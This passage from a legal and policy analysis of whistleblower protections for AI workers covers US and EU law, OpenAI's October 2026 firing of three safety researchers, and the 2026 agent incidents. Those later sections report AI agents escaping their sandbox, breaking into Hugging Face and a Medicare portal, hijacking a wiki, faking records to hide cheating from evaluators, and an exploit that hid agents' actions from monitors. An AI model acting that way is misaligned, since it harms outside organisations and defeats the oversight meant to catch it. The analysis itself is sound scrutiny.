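- She reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to someone being physically harmed.
- She reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem.

The last exception fits the usual case in AI safety, where managers have read the test results and decided to release the model anyway. The exception for minors would help an employee who expects a chatbot to encourage teenagers to kill themselves.

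The exception for imminent danger is riskier to rely on. Its wording requires that the danger actually exist, while three of the other exceptions require only a reasonable belief. If a tester calls the FBI about a model that seems about to escape, and the alarm turns out to be caused by a logging error, the employer could argue that she had to tell her supervisor first. A careful lawyer would advise her to email her supervisor before calling.

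The rule delays warnings to the government. The length of the delay is hard to estimate because the statute does not define a "reasonable opportunity", and a company could claim to need weeks to study a model's behaviour. In practice the rule probably adds little delay, since most people complain to their employer first anyway.

### The RAISE Act's lost whistleblower section

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, originally included its own whistleblower protections. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers and their contractors from preventing or punishing reports of an "unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm", even if the company was obeying the law. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Workers could report to the developer or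 the state attorney general. The protections covered corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

The section was still in the bill on 12 May, when Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) described it. The version that the legislature passed in June, also titled *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), does not include it. The bill's sponsor in the Assembly, Alex Bores, had said that one of the bill's four aims was to have companies not fire employees who flag risks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) quotes his explanation that the Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the section.

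New York's section 740 already provides most of the protection that the deleted section would have, but not all of it. Section 740 has no casualty threshold and lets workers report to far more officials. However, the deleted section would have banned contracts that prevent reporting and let workers go straight to the attorney general. It also defined contractors to include firms that assess critical risks for a developer, so it came much closer than section 740 to protecting external evaluators.

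Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no whistleblower section but leaves rights under other laws intact. Its duties largely copy SB 53's, except that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, not 15 days. Section 740 covers violations of any state law, so from that date it will protect workers in New York who report breaches of the RAISE Act.

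The Act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services and lets any "member of the public" report a critical safety incident to it. An engineer could use this route without saying where she works. The office must review reports from companies, but it only "may" review reports from the public. An insider who hides her position to protect herself therefore also gives officials less reason to read her report.

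Illinois, by contrast, kept whistleblower terms in its frontier AI law, SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Section 20 of the law, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, closely follows the protections for covered employees in California's SB 53, including the anonymous internal channel. Unlike California, Illinois lets covered employees report to the same emergency agency that receives the companies' incident reports. Other employees keep their rights under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amends to protect good-faith reports of breaches of the new law, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

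### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (Directive 2019/1937) sets minimum standards that each EU country must write into its own law. To sue a private employer, a worker must rely on the national law that implements the directive, not the directive itself.

The directive covers anyone who learns of a breach through work: employees, former employees, job applicants, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, and staff of contractors and suppliers. It also protects people who help the whistleblower, colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, and organisations connected with the whistleblower. Protection for connected organisations could matter a great deal to external evaluators. If a developer cancelled an evaluator's contract because one of the evaluator's employees had reported the developer, both the employee and the evaluator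 would have a claim. Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 extends protection that far.

Under the EU directive, companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the whistleblower within three months what they have done about it. The directive encourages people to report internally first where that would work, but they may go directly to an outside authority, which normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

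Unlike the American statutes, the directive sometimes protects people who go to the press. A worker may make a public disclosure in any of these situations:

- She has reported to an outside authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
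- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because the authority is colluding with the company.

Mills's anonymous sources, who described unreleased models to the press, would have had at least an arguable defence under these rules if they had worked in Paris, provided they were describing a breach of EU law.

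The directive reverses the burden of proof. A worker has to show that she made a report and then suffered harm, such as losing her job. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on other, properly justified grounds. This rule is easier for the worker than the split burden under Sarbanes-Oxley and SB 53.

The directive also deals with trade secrets much more clearly than American law does. A worker isn't liable for disclosing confidential information, whatever her contract says, if she had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing it was necessary to reveal a breach. She could still be prosecuted for a separate crime committed to get the information, such as hacking. No agreement, including an arbitration clause signed in advance, can waive her rights.

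### From the directive to the AI Act

The directive protects reports of breaches of certain EU laws but not reports of lawful dangers, so on this point it looks narrower than section 740. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, closes much of this gap. Article 87 applies the directive to reports of infringements of the Act, with protection from 2 August 2026, as Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reported.

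The AI Act's strictest duties for developers concern general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, falls into this category. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, so a company that ignores a serious danger in such a model has probably broken the law. A tester in Dublin who found the same biological weapons problem as the Manhattan tester could report it as a failure to reduce a systemic risk, without relying on a danger standard.

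Protection is weakest for unreleased models, where the gap between what insiders and officials know is largest. The Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market, so a model used only internally may fall outside it. An employee who knows that such a model is dangerous might have to report a narrower breach, such as the company's failure to notify the European Commission within two weeks that the model has passed the threshold.

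### The AI Office's inbox

The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. In November 2025 the office opened an online inbox for reports from people "professionally connected" to the developers it supervises (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, says this group includes employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies.

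A person can use the whistleblower tool to report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. She can later return to the inbox to check on her report and answer questions while staying anonymous. This is an advantage over an anonymous letter, because a technical report usually raises questions that only the sender can answer. According to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a page from Latvia's central bank, the tool takes reports about developers of general-purpose models and about other AI systems that the office supervises directly. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* describes a separate form for members of the public, who must identify themselves.

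The inbox opened about eight months before the legal protection began. The Commission acknowledged the gap and pointed to the tool's strong encryption, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. Encryption protects a message in transit, but a report containing a test result that only four people have seen could still reveal who sent it.

It is unclear how many people have used the AI Office's tool. The directive calls for EU countries to send the Commission yearly statistics on whistleblower reports, but these cover reports to national authorities, not to the AI Office. A yearly count, like the one California's attorney general must publish from 2027, would show whether insiders trust the tool.

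### What the office can do with a report

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include the source code. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

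A whistleblower's report is most useful when the office is deciding what information to request. A request has to specify what the office wants, and officials who don't know that an evaluation took place are unlikely to ask for it. If an anonymous message said that a company ran a cyberattack test in May and left it out of its safety documents, they would know which file to request. If the company then sent incomplete or misleading documents, it could be fined for that alone, and the office would have evidence that did not depend on the whistleblower.

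This is much more than California's attorney general can do about a danger that breaks no law. But the AI Office does not have to investigate after a report, and evaluating a model takes time. The office can also more easily act on a model that Europeans already use than stop a release in the United States.

### Gaps between EU countries

National laws vary because the directive sets only a minimum. Countries had until December 2021 to implement it, and most were late. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Luxembourg and Estonia to make payments for their delays, with Germany owing €34 million. A Commission review in July 2024 found faults in several national laws, including in the subjects they covered and their protection against retaliation.

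Some countries go further than the directive. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act lets a worker report that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, whether or not the employer has broken a law. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Dublin, so an engineer there has something close to New York's danger standard along with the EU's reversed burden of proof. A colleague in a country that implemented only the minimum would have to find a breach. Each country also decides whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports, although the AI Office accepts them from anywhere in the EU.

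### A researcher in San Francisco

Suppose a safety researcher at a company in San Francisco, who lives and works there, wants to rely on one of these laws.

She can almost certainly send a report, because the AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and she is professionally connected to such a company. From January she can also report a critical safety incident to New York's new office as a member of the public.

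If a Californian reported her Californian employer to the AI Office, her only real protection would be her anonymity. The directive works through the employment laws of EU countries, which generally apply based on where a person works, so a French or Irish court would have little reason to hear her case. If the company fired her, she would have to sue at home, where section 1102.5 protects reports about state and federal law but not EU law. SB 53's list of recipients does not include the AI Office either. Even the federal trade-secret immunity would probably not cover her, since it applies to confidential reports to federal, state and local officials, which almost certainly means American ones.

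Section 740 doesn't say whether it covers people who work outside New York. It lets a worker sue in the county where her employer has its main office, but that rule determines where in the state a case belongs, not whether the statute applies. In *Hoffman v. Parade Publications* (2010), New York's highest court held that the state's discrimination laws did not protect a man who worked in Atlanta, even though he said managers in New York had decided to fire him, because he felt the effect outside New York. A court might treat section 740 differently, but a researcher in San Francisco would be unwise to rely on that.

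A teammate of hers who works in New York, at the company's office or from home, can report a dangerous but lawful model under section 740 without being a covered employee. A teammate in Dublin can send the AI Office the test results themselves. As frontier developers open more offices, officials may hear about a model built in California from someone who works on it in another state or country, but only if companies give those offices access to safety results. A company that wanted to avoid such reports could keep its evaluations in San Francisco.

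## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute largely about their contact with private safety organisations. Whistleblower laws mostly protect workers who go to their employer or to an official, rather than to private organisations like these.

### The leak inquiry

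Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the July breach of Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examine its internal records of the breach, with Korbak as their technical contact. Wang had popularised "pacing", the idea of slowing the most advanced AI work so that safety research can catch up.

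The inquiry that led to the firings began after The Information, a technology news site, reported on 1 September that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this "chain of thought" to catch misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on why companies should preserve it. By August 2026 Balesni was also urging OpenAI to join its rivals in promising not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. The leak concerned the same subject, which probably helps explain why suspicion fell on the group.

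Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI came to suspect the three of passing secret model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs of the breach, so Korbak had a work reason to talk to him. According to the article, security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI summoned them to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

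Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential material. The three researchers say they have never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

### Two accounts of the firings

OpenAI published its fullest explanation on 9 October. In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the inquiry found a breach of trust beyond what they had described. It also said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR, whose report KJZZ carries, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes a later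 reference to a "pattern of misconduct", again without details.

The researchers set out their side in a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees on 8 October. In the passages quoted by Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they say that they acted "within the working norms of the time" and kept board members and top executives informed of their outside contacts. They add that they were not The Information's source. In posts and interviews they also described what OpenAI had told each of them:

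| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with METR through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets from what he shared |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

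Korbak says OpenAI gave him no written reason for firing him. In his post, quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni called the firings "pretextual".

OpenAI's explanation for firing Wang is the hardest to follow. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the email access itself, which contradicts what Wang says she was told when she was fired. OpenAI may have objected to something she did with the contents, but it has not said so.

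Many outsiders believed the researchers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, attributes this to OpenAI's record of vague explanations for departures, while accepting that a company may have legal and ethical reasons not to discuss a former employee. That record justifies suspicion, but it isn't evidence of what these three people did. The researchers have a strong interest in being believed, though their account is more specific than OpenAI's and easier to disprove if OpenAI has documents that contradict it.

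### Is telling an evaluator a protected disclosure?

Even if OpenAI had fired Korbak for telling METR about a serious danger, he would probably have no whistleblower claim based on that conversation.

Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 lists private evaluators among the people to whom an employee may report. METR had no authority over Korbak and did not employ him, so it does not count as a manager or a colleague either. The evaluator clause that the legislature deleted from SB 53 would not have helped him, because it covered only reports by evaluators.

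A lawyer could argue that METR was acting as OpenAI's own investigator, so telling METR was like telling its compliance department. The argument is sensible, but it conflicts with the wording of both statutes, which refer to an employee who can investigate.

OpenAI's permission to talk to METR doesn't protect researchers from being fired either. A conversation the company approves is part of the researcher's job, and an at-will employer can generally fire someone for how they do their job. Section 1102.5 protects people whose job is to report problems, but only when they report to someone the statute lists.

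The three researchers' complaints inside OpenAI are a better basis for a claim. Balesni discussed his proposal with a senior executive and a board member, and Korbak objected internally that METR would not get enough access. The executive probably qualifies to receive protected reports, and researchers who worked on monitoring AI agents are very likely covered employees under SB 53.

The researchers would still have to show that they had reported a violation of law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A judge could see a warning that future designs may be harder to monitor as one side of a research debate. Their case would be much stronger if they had reported that a particular model acted without its monitors noticing, with logs to prove it. If OpenAI's published safety framework promised to keep models' reasoning readable, a plan to drop that safeguard could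 also count as a violation.

### If the evaluator worked for a government

If the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had done METR's work, SB 53 would have protected a covered employee who told the centre's staff about a catastrophic risk, because the centre is a federal authority. Its lack of regulatory power would not matter. OpenAI could not have enforced a policy that prevented such a report, though it could probably still have required staff to use an approved messaging system for everyday work with the centre.

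An engineer outside the safety team, who may have only section 1102.5 to rely on, would also need reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the law.

Disclosures to a foreign government's evaluator may not have the same protection. The UK's AI Security Institute tests American models, but it is not a federal authority under SB 53, and a California court would be unlikely to treat it as a "government agency" under section 1102.5.

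An evaluator could also be a private organisation working under a government contract. Immunity under federal trade-secret law covers information that reaches an official "directly or indirectly". An employee who gave test results in confidence to such an evaluator, solely so that it could pass them to an agency investigating a suspected violation, would therefore have a reasonable argument for immunity from a trade-secret claim.

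California could close most of this gap by adding to SB 53's list any external evaluator to whom the developer has given access. These evaluators already sign confidentiality agreements, so the risk to secrets is far smaller than with a journalist. Developers would object that employees could then ignore the limits in those agreements. The legislature could address this by protecting employees who describe the danger, but not those who transfer a model's design.

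### How a worker proves pretext

A pretext is a false reason that an employer gives to hide the real one. Under the split burden of proof in SB 53 and section 1102.5, a worker doesn't have to prove pretext, only that her protected report contributed to the firing. In practice, the two sides usually still argue about pretext, because the worker's best reply to the employer's reason is that it isn't credible.

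Courts seldom see a memo admitting to retaliation, so they look at how soon the firing followed the report, whether the employer's explanation has changed, whether it followed its usual procedures, and how it treated other people who broke the same rule. The last is often the most persuasive. Korbak says disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" across Silicon Valley. If other OpenAI staff had used them with outsiders on work unrelated to safety and kept their jobs, the company's explanation would look weak.

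OpenAI would have evidence of its own. Its inquiry began with a real leak, it had chosen Korbak to work with METR, and it had tolerated a good deal of criticism from him. Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Korbak, while still at the company, wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad that he was allowed to say so. More than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies had signed the July letter calling for a slowdown, so signing it can hardly explain the three firings.

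In April 2024 OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI could cite his case to show that it enforces its confidentiality rules consistently. The researchers fired in 2026 could point out that Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board, and that OpenAI at least told him which action he was being fired for.

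The employer also holds most of the evidence, including the investigation file and the disciplinary records of other staff. The researchers can't use any Signal messages that have disappeared to show that their chats were harmless. OpenAI could say that it can't describe the leak in open court without repeating the secret, although judges have ways of handling confidential evidence.

OpenAI's firing of a senior safety executive in January 2026, which she also disputes, presents a different difficulty. The company's stated reason, sexual discrimination, is unrelated to her complaints about a product launch and child safety. A court would therefore want to know when the complaint against her arose, who investigated it, and whether OpenAI had fired other managers over similar findings. OpenAI's account would be much stronger if the complaint came before her objections, and hers would be stronger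 if managers went looking for misconduct afterwards. Even if the accusation was false, she would have no claim under these statutes unless her objections were protected disclosures.

OpenAI told the Journal that Signal was not the *sole* reason for the October firings, which comes close to admitting that the outside contacts mattered. The three researchers may therefore find it easier to prove why OpenAI fired them than to prove that the firings were illegal.

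### What OpenAI has a right to keep secret

OpenAI has good reasons to control what leaves the company. The design of a new model may be its most valuable secret, and a description of it can help a rival even without the model itself. Anthropic shares this concern. When it agreed in October to give METR's staff "employee-like access", it told its employees to share information with them but excluded some categories, including model architectures, because of the high risk of leaks.

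Security details are also sensitive. METR and Redwood each placed a researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August and found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, as The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports. Publishing the exploit before OpenAI fixed it would have shown attackers, and possibly future models, how to avoid the monitors. Both researchers worked on devices that stayed on OpenAI's premises.

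A company that gives evaluators access also needs to know what information they have received. Signal protects messages from outside eavesdroppers, but once messages disappear, the employer cannot check what its staff sent. Korbak and Greenblatt already had an approved channel, OpenAI's internal Slack, and a rule confining all such conversations to it would have been reasonable and easy to follow.

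It is less clear that OpenAI had made the rule plain. In their letter, the researchers asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". OpenAI calls its policies on sensitive information clear, but a policy can be clear about model designs and still give little guidance on which app to use when a researcher's job is to talk to an auditor. Anthropic's list of exclusions is a better approach, because an employee can check it before a conversation.

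### The reaction in Congress

Members of Congress had been asking about outside access to OpenAI before the firings. On 9 September Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Altman that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures. Three weeks later the company fired the man who had been the auditors' technical contact.

On the day the news broke, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," Common Dreams reported. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns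 or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

These are the right questions, but OpenAI does not have to answer a letter, and the members who signed this one were in the House minority. When Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, its committees will be able to subpoena OpenAI's investigation file. The file would show whether the company had evidence of a leak, and perhaps what the researchers had been trying to warn about.

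The researchers went to OpenAI's board and then to the public. No lawsuit or agency complaint from them seems to have become public by late November. That is weak evidence about the strength of their case, since workers in California usually have years to sue over retaliation.

### The White House Accord and the new evaluators

On 29 September, two days before the firings, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the government and leading AI companies. One of its four commitments is to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so.

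The firings did not necessarily break the accord, which has no legal force. By Koch's own description, a company promises to work with an evaluator, which leaves the company free to decide what its staff may tell the evaluator. But the promise is much less useful if staff are afraid to talk, because evaluators need employees to tell them which logs to ask for.

OpenAI did go ahead with outside evaluation, announcing agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. So the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to drop METR has not come true. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, partly to find out whether models try to subvert the company's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's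 own alignment tests.

Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but fall short of Altman's 12 September pledge to match Anthropic, which had promised evaluators the same access as employees (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo says its access has a defined scope.

Apollo's terms for publication are better than those of the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

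This rule guards against publishing gossip, but it could expose a source. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week during training. If Apollo can't find this in the logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm it, and OpenAI then learns that somebody talked. If only five people knew, OpenAI may be able to work out who. The engineer would have had no clear legal protection for telling Apollo.

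### Are OpenAI's staff afraid?

The three researchers say other employees are now deterred from raising concerns. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns, and Wang worried that employees would not tell auditors "what's really going on". The researchers are well placed to hear about such fears, but they are relaying private conversations and have an interest in criticizing the company.

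OpenAI responds that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's current staff had not commented on the firings. They could be silent out of fear, or out of an ordinary reluctance to discuss colleagues whom the company has just accused of misconduct.

Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff from before and after the firings, so the size of any effect on them is a guess. There was probably some effect, because the company fired three well-known safety researchers at once after looking at their personal phones, and gave no details. Even if OpenAI was entirely right about the three, colleagues who don't know what they did can't tell which of their own conversations would be safe.

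The new evaluators may provide better evidence. Apollo has said that its two public reports will list questions it could not assess, so readers may be able to tell if employees avoid its team.

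## What officials learned from insiders during the 2026 AI incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing got into the systems of several outside organisations. For some of these incidents, published documents show the dates when somebody at the company first knew and when officials first heard. The gap between those dates is the most time a whistleblower could have saved. The actual saving would usually have been smaller, because an employee has to recognise what she has seen, decide to report it and find an official who will read the report.

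### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Staff had seen related trouble since May, when agents in training started leaving one another notes on an internal service and some reached the internet against the rules. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives these dates:

| Date | What somebody at OpenAI knew | Days before the break-in began |
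|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents were exchanging notes and reaching the internet without permission | 46 |
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking evaluation were using the internal service to move through the network | 14 |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the service | 6 |
| 20 July | The agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | None |

In June, on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. In July, OpenAI took the service offline, added protections and restarted its hacking evaluations two days later. The agents found another way out the next day.

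Officials learned of the break-in from its victim, Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. No OpenAI employee seems to have been in a position to report the break-in itself before Hugging Face did. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had been told.

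Staff knew about the earlier warning signs, but officials apparently didn't. Some officials may have heard about them privately, since OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. The first full public account came on 26 August, 92 days after the internal team's observation.

A tip to an official in late May could have helped, even though no American agency had the power to stop the tests. OpenAI writes that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp that the message board existed or how important it was. A call from an official asking about it would probably have changed that. A report through the company's own anonymous channel might have too, though SB 53 requires companies to pass such reports to directors only once a quarter.

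There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted to report the problem but was afraid to. According to the company, the people who saw the warning signs did not think they were serious enough to stop work, and whistleblower protection does not prompt reports from people who aren't alarmed. But OpenAI would rather admit to misjudging a warning than to ignoring one. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, thinks the evidence shows that OpenAI knew of rogue behaviour and let the tests continue.

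### Would SB 53 have protected an earlier report?

The company may have had no duty to report the breach to California. Most kinds of critical safety incident require harm that the breach did not cause, so only the deception category could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubt that it does, mainly because it would be hard to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

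KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is more definite, partly because it interprets SB 53 as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

Evidence published since July has also strengthened the case for a duty to report. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI has since found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating from the evaluator. METR found faked records of agents' actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though on a small scale, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The remaining obstacle is the catastrophic risk requirement,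 because a break-in that injured nobody falls far short of 50 deaths. The break-in did show, however, that the agents could attack a real company without anyone directing them.

Even under a clear duty to report, California might have heard too late, because companies have 15 days to report. If the 15 days had started on 26 May, California would have heard by 10 June, a month before the break-in. If they had started with the alert on 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, the day after the break-in began.

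An employee who went to the state attorney general on her own in May would have had a weak claim to protection. She would have seen only agents going online to find files they needed for their tasks, so she would have struggled to argue that she reasonably feared mass harm. OpenAI later found that some agents had also used other people's leaked login details that month. An employee who knew this could reasonably have suspected a computer crime, and section 1102.5 would probably have protected her whatever her job was. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the internal team knew it at the time.

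She would have been better protected by 27 June, and much better protected by 5 July. By then the models had taken over one of their developer's own servers during a hacking test, with their usual safeguards off. A covered employee could reasonably have argued that such models might do the same to a hospital or a power company. But she would have had only six days left to make a useful report, and the office receiving it was still short of AI expertise.

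An employee could still have told officials something new after OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. The warnings of May and June did not become public for another 36 days, while lawmakers were trying to work out how the breach had happened. SB 53 would have protected an employee who reported the warnings if she reasonably believed that OpenAI's public statements were materially misleading about catastrophic risk, but that is hard to argue when the statements only omitted the warnings.

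### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken far too long. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the days between the first access and the email, which is 83 by Australian dates because it was already 19 June there. But for most of that time, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the access.

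The company found the incident during a review of old training and evaluation runs begun after the Hugging Face breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* dates the discovery to August. Documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament show that OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. So staff knew for 29 to 40 days before the company told anyone in Australia. A whistleblower could have alerted Australia up to that much sooner, but no insider could have reported the incident in the 44 to 55 days before the company found it.

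Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Hugging Face had detected its own intruder, but Services Australia had missed this one for almost three months. When an agency misses a breach, officials depend entirely on the company, or someone who works there, to tell them.

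An earlier warning would have let Services Australia close the security hole sooner, though it could not have undone the breach. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, at least 34 days after OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident. Anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it in the meantime.

The government caused some of the delay. OpenAI had written to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. They opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and took until 15 September to confirm the problem. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, only after confirming it. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. A whistleblower's message to the same inbox might have fared worse, since the inbox also attracts hoaxes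 and the message would not have come from OpenAI's security team.

SB 53 could not have protected anyone in June, because nobody knew of the incident. An engineer in San Francisco who learned of it in August could not have relied on SB 53 either, because non-sensitive health statistics don't amount to a catastrophic risk and an Australian agency is not on the law's list of recipients. Section 1102.5 might have protected her if she had told the FBI that she suspected a violation of American computer-crime law, although OpenAI would have pointed out that nobody there had intended the intrusion. American officials would then have had to pass the news to Canberra. Emailing the Australian government directly would have been most useful, but she would probably have had no protection for doing so.

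### Incidents that came out in September and October

In early September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI discussed the incident publicly only after the story appeared, and did not immediately explain what it had known or why it had waited. Koch and his co-authors write that the company kept the incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Without exact dates, the best available estimate is that an insider could have revealed it weeks earlier. Damage to a wiki is far below SB 53's threshold, so a covered employee who reported it would have had to rely on a suspected violation of law for protection.

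According to the same commentary, OpenAI refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents when they asked. An employee who told them would have taken a considerable risk, because SB 53 may not cover reports to members of Congress and most of these incidents were too small to count as catastrophic risks.

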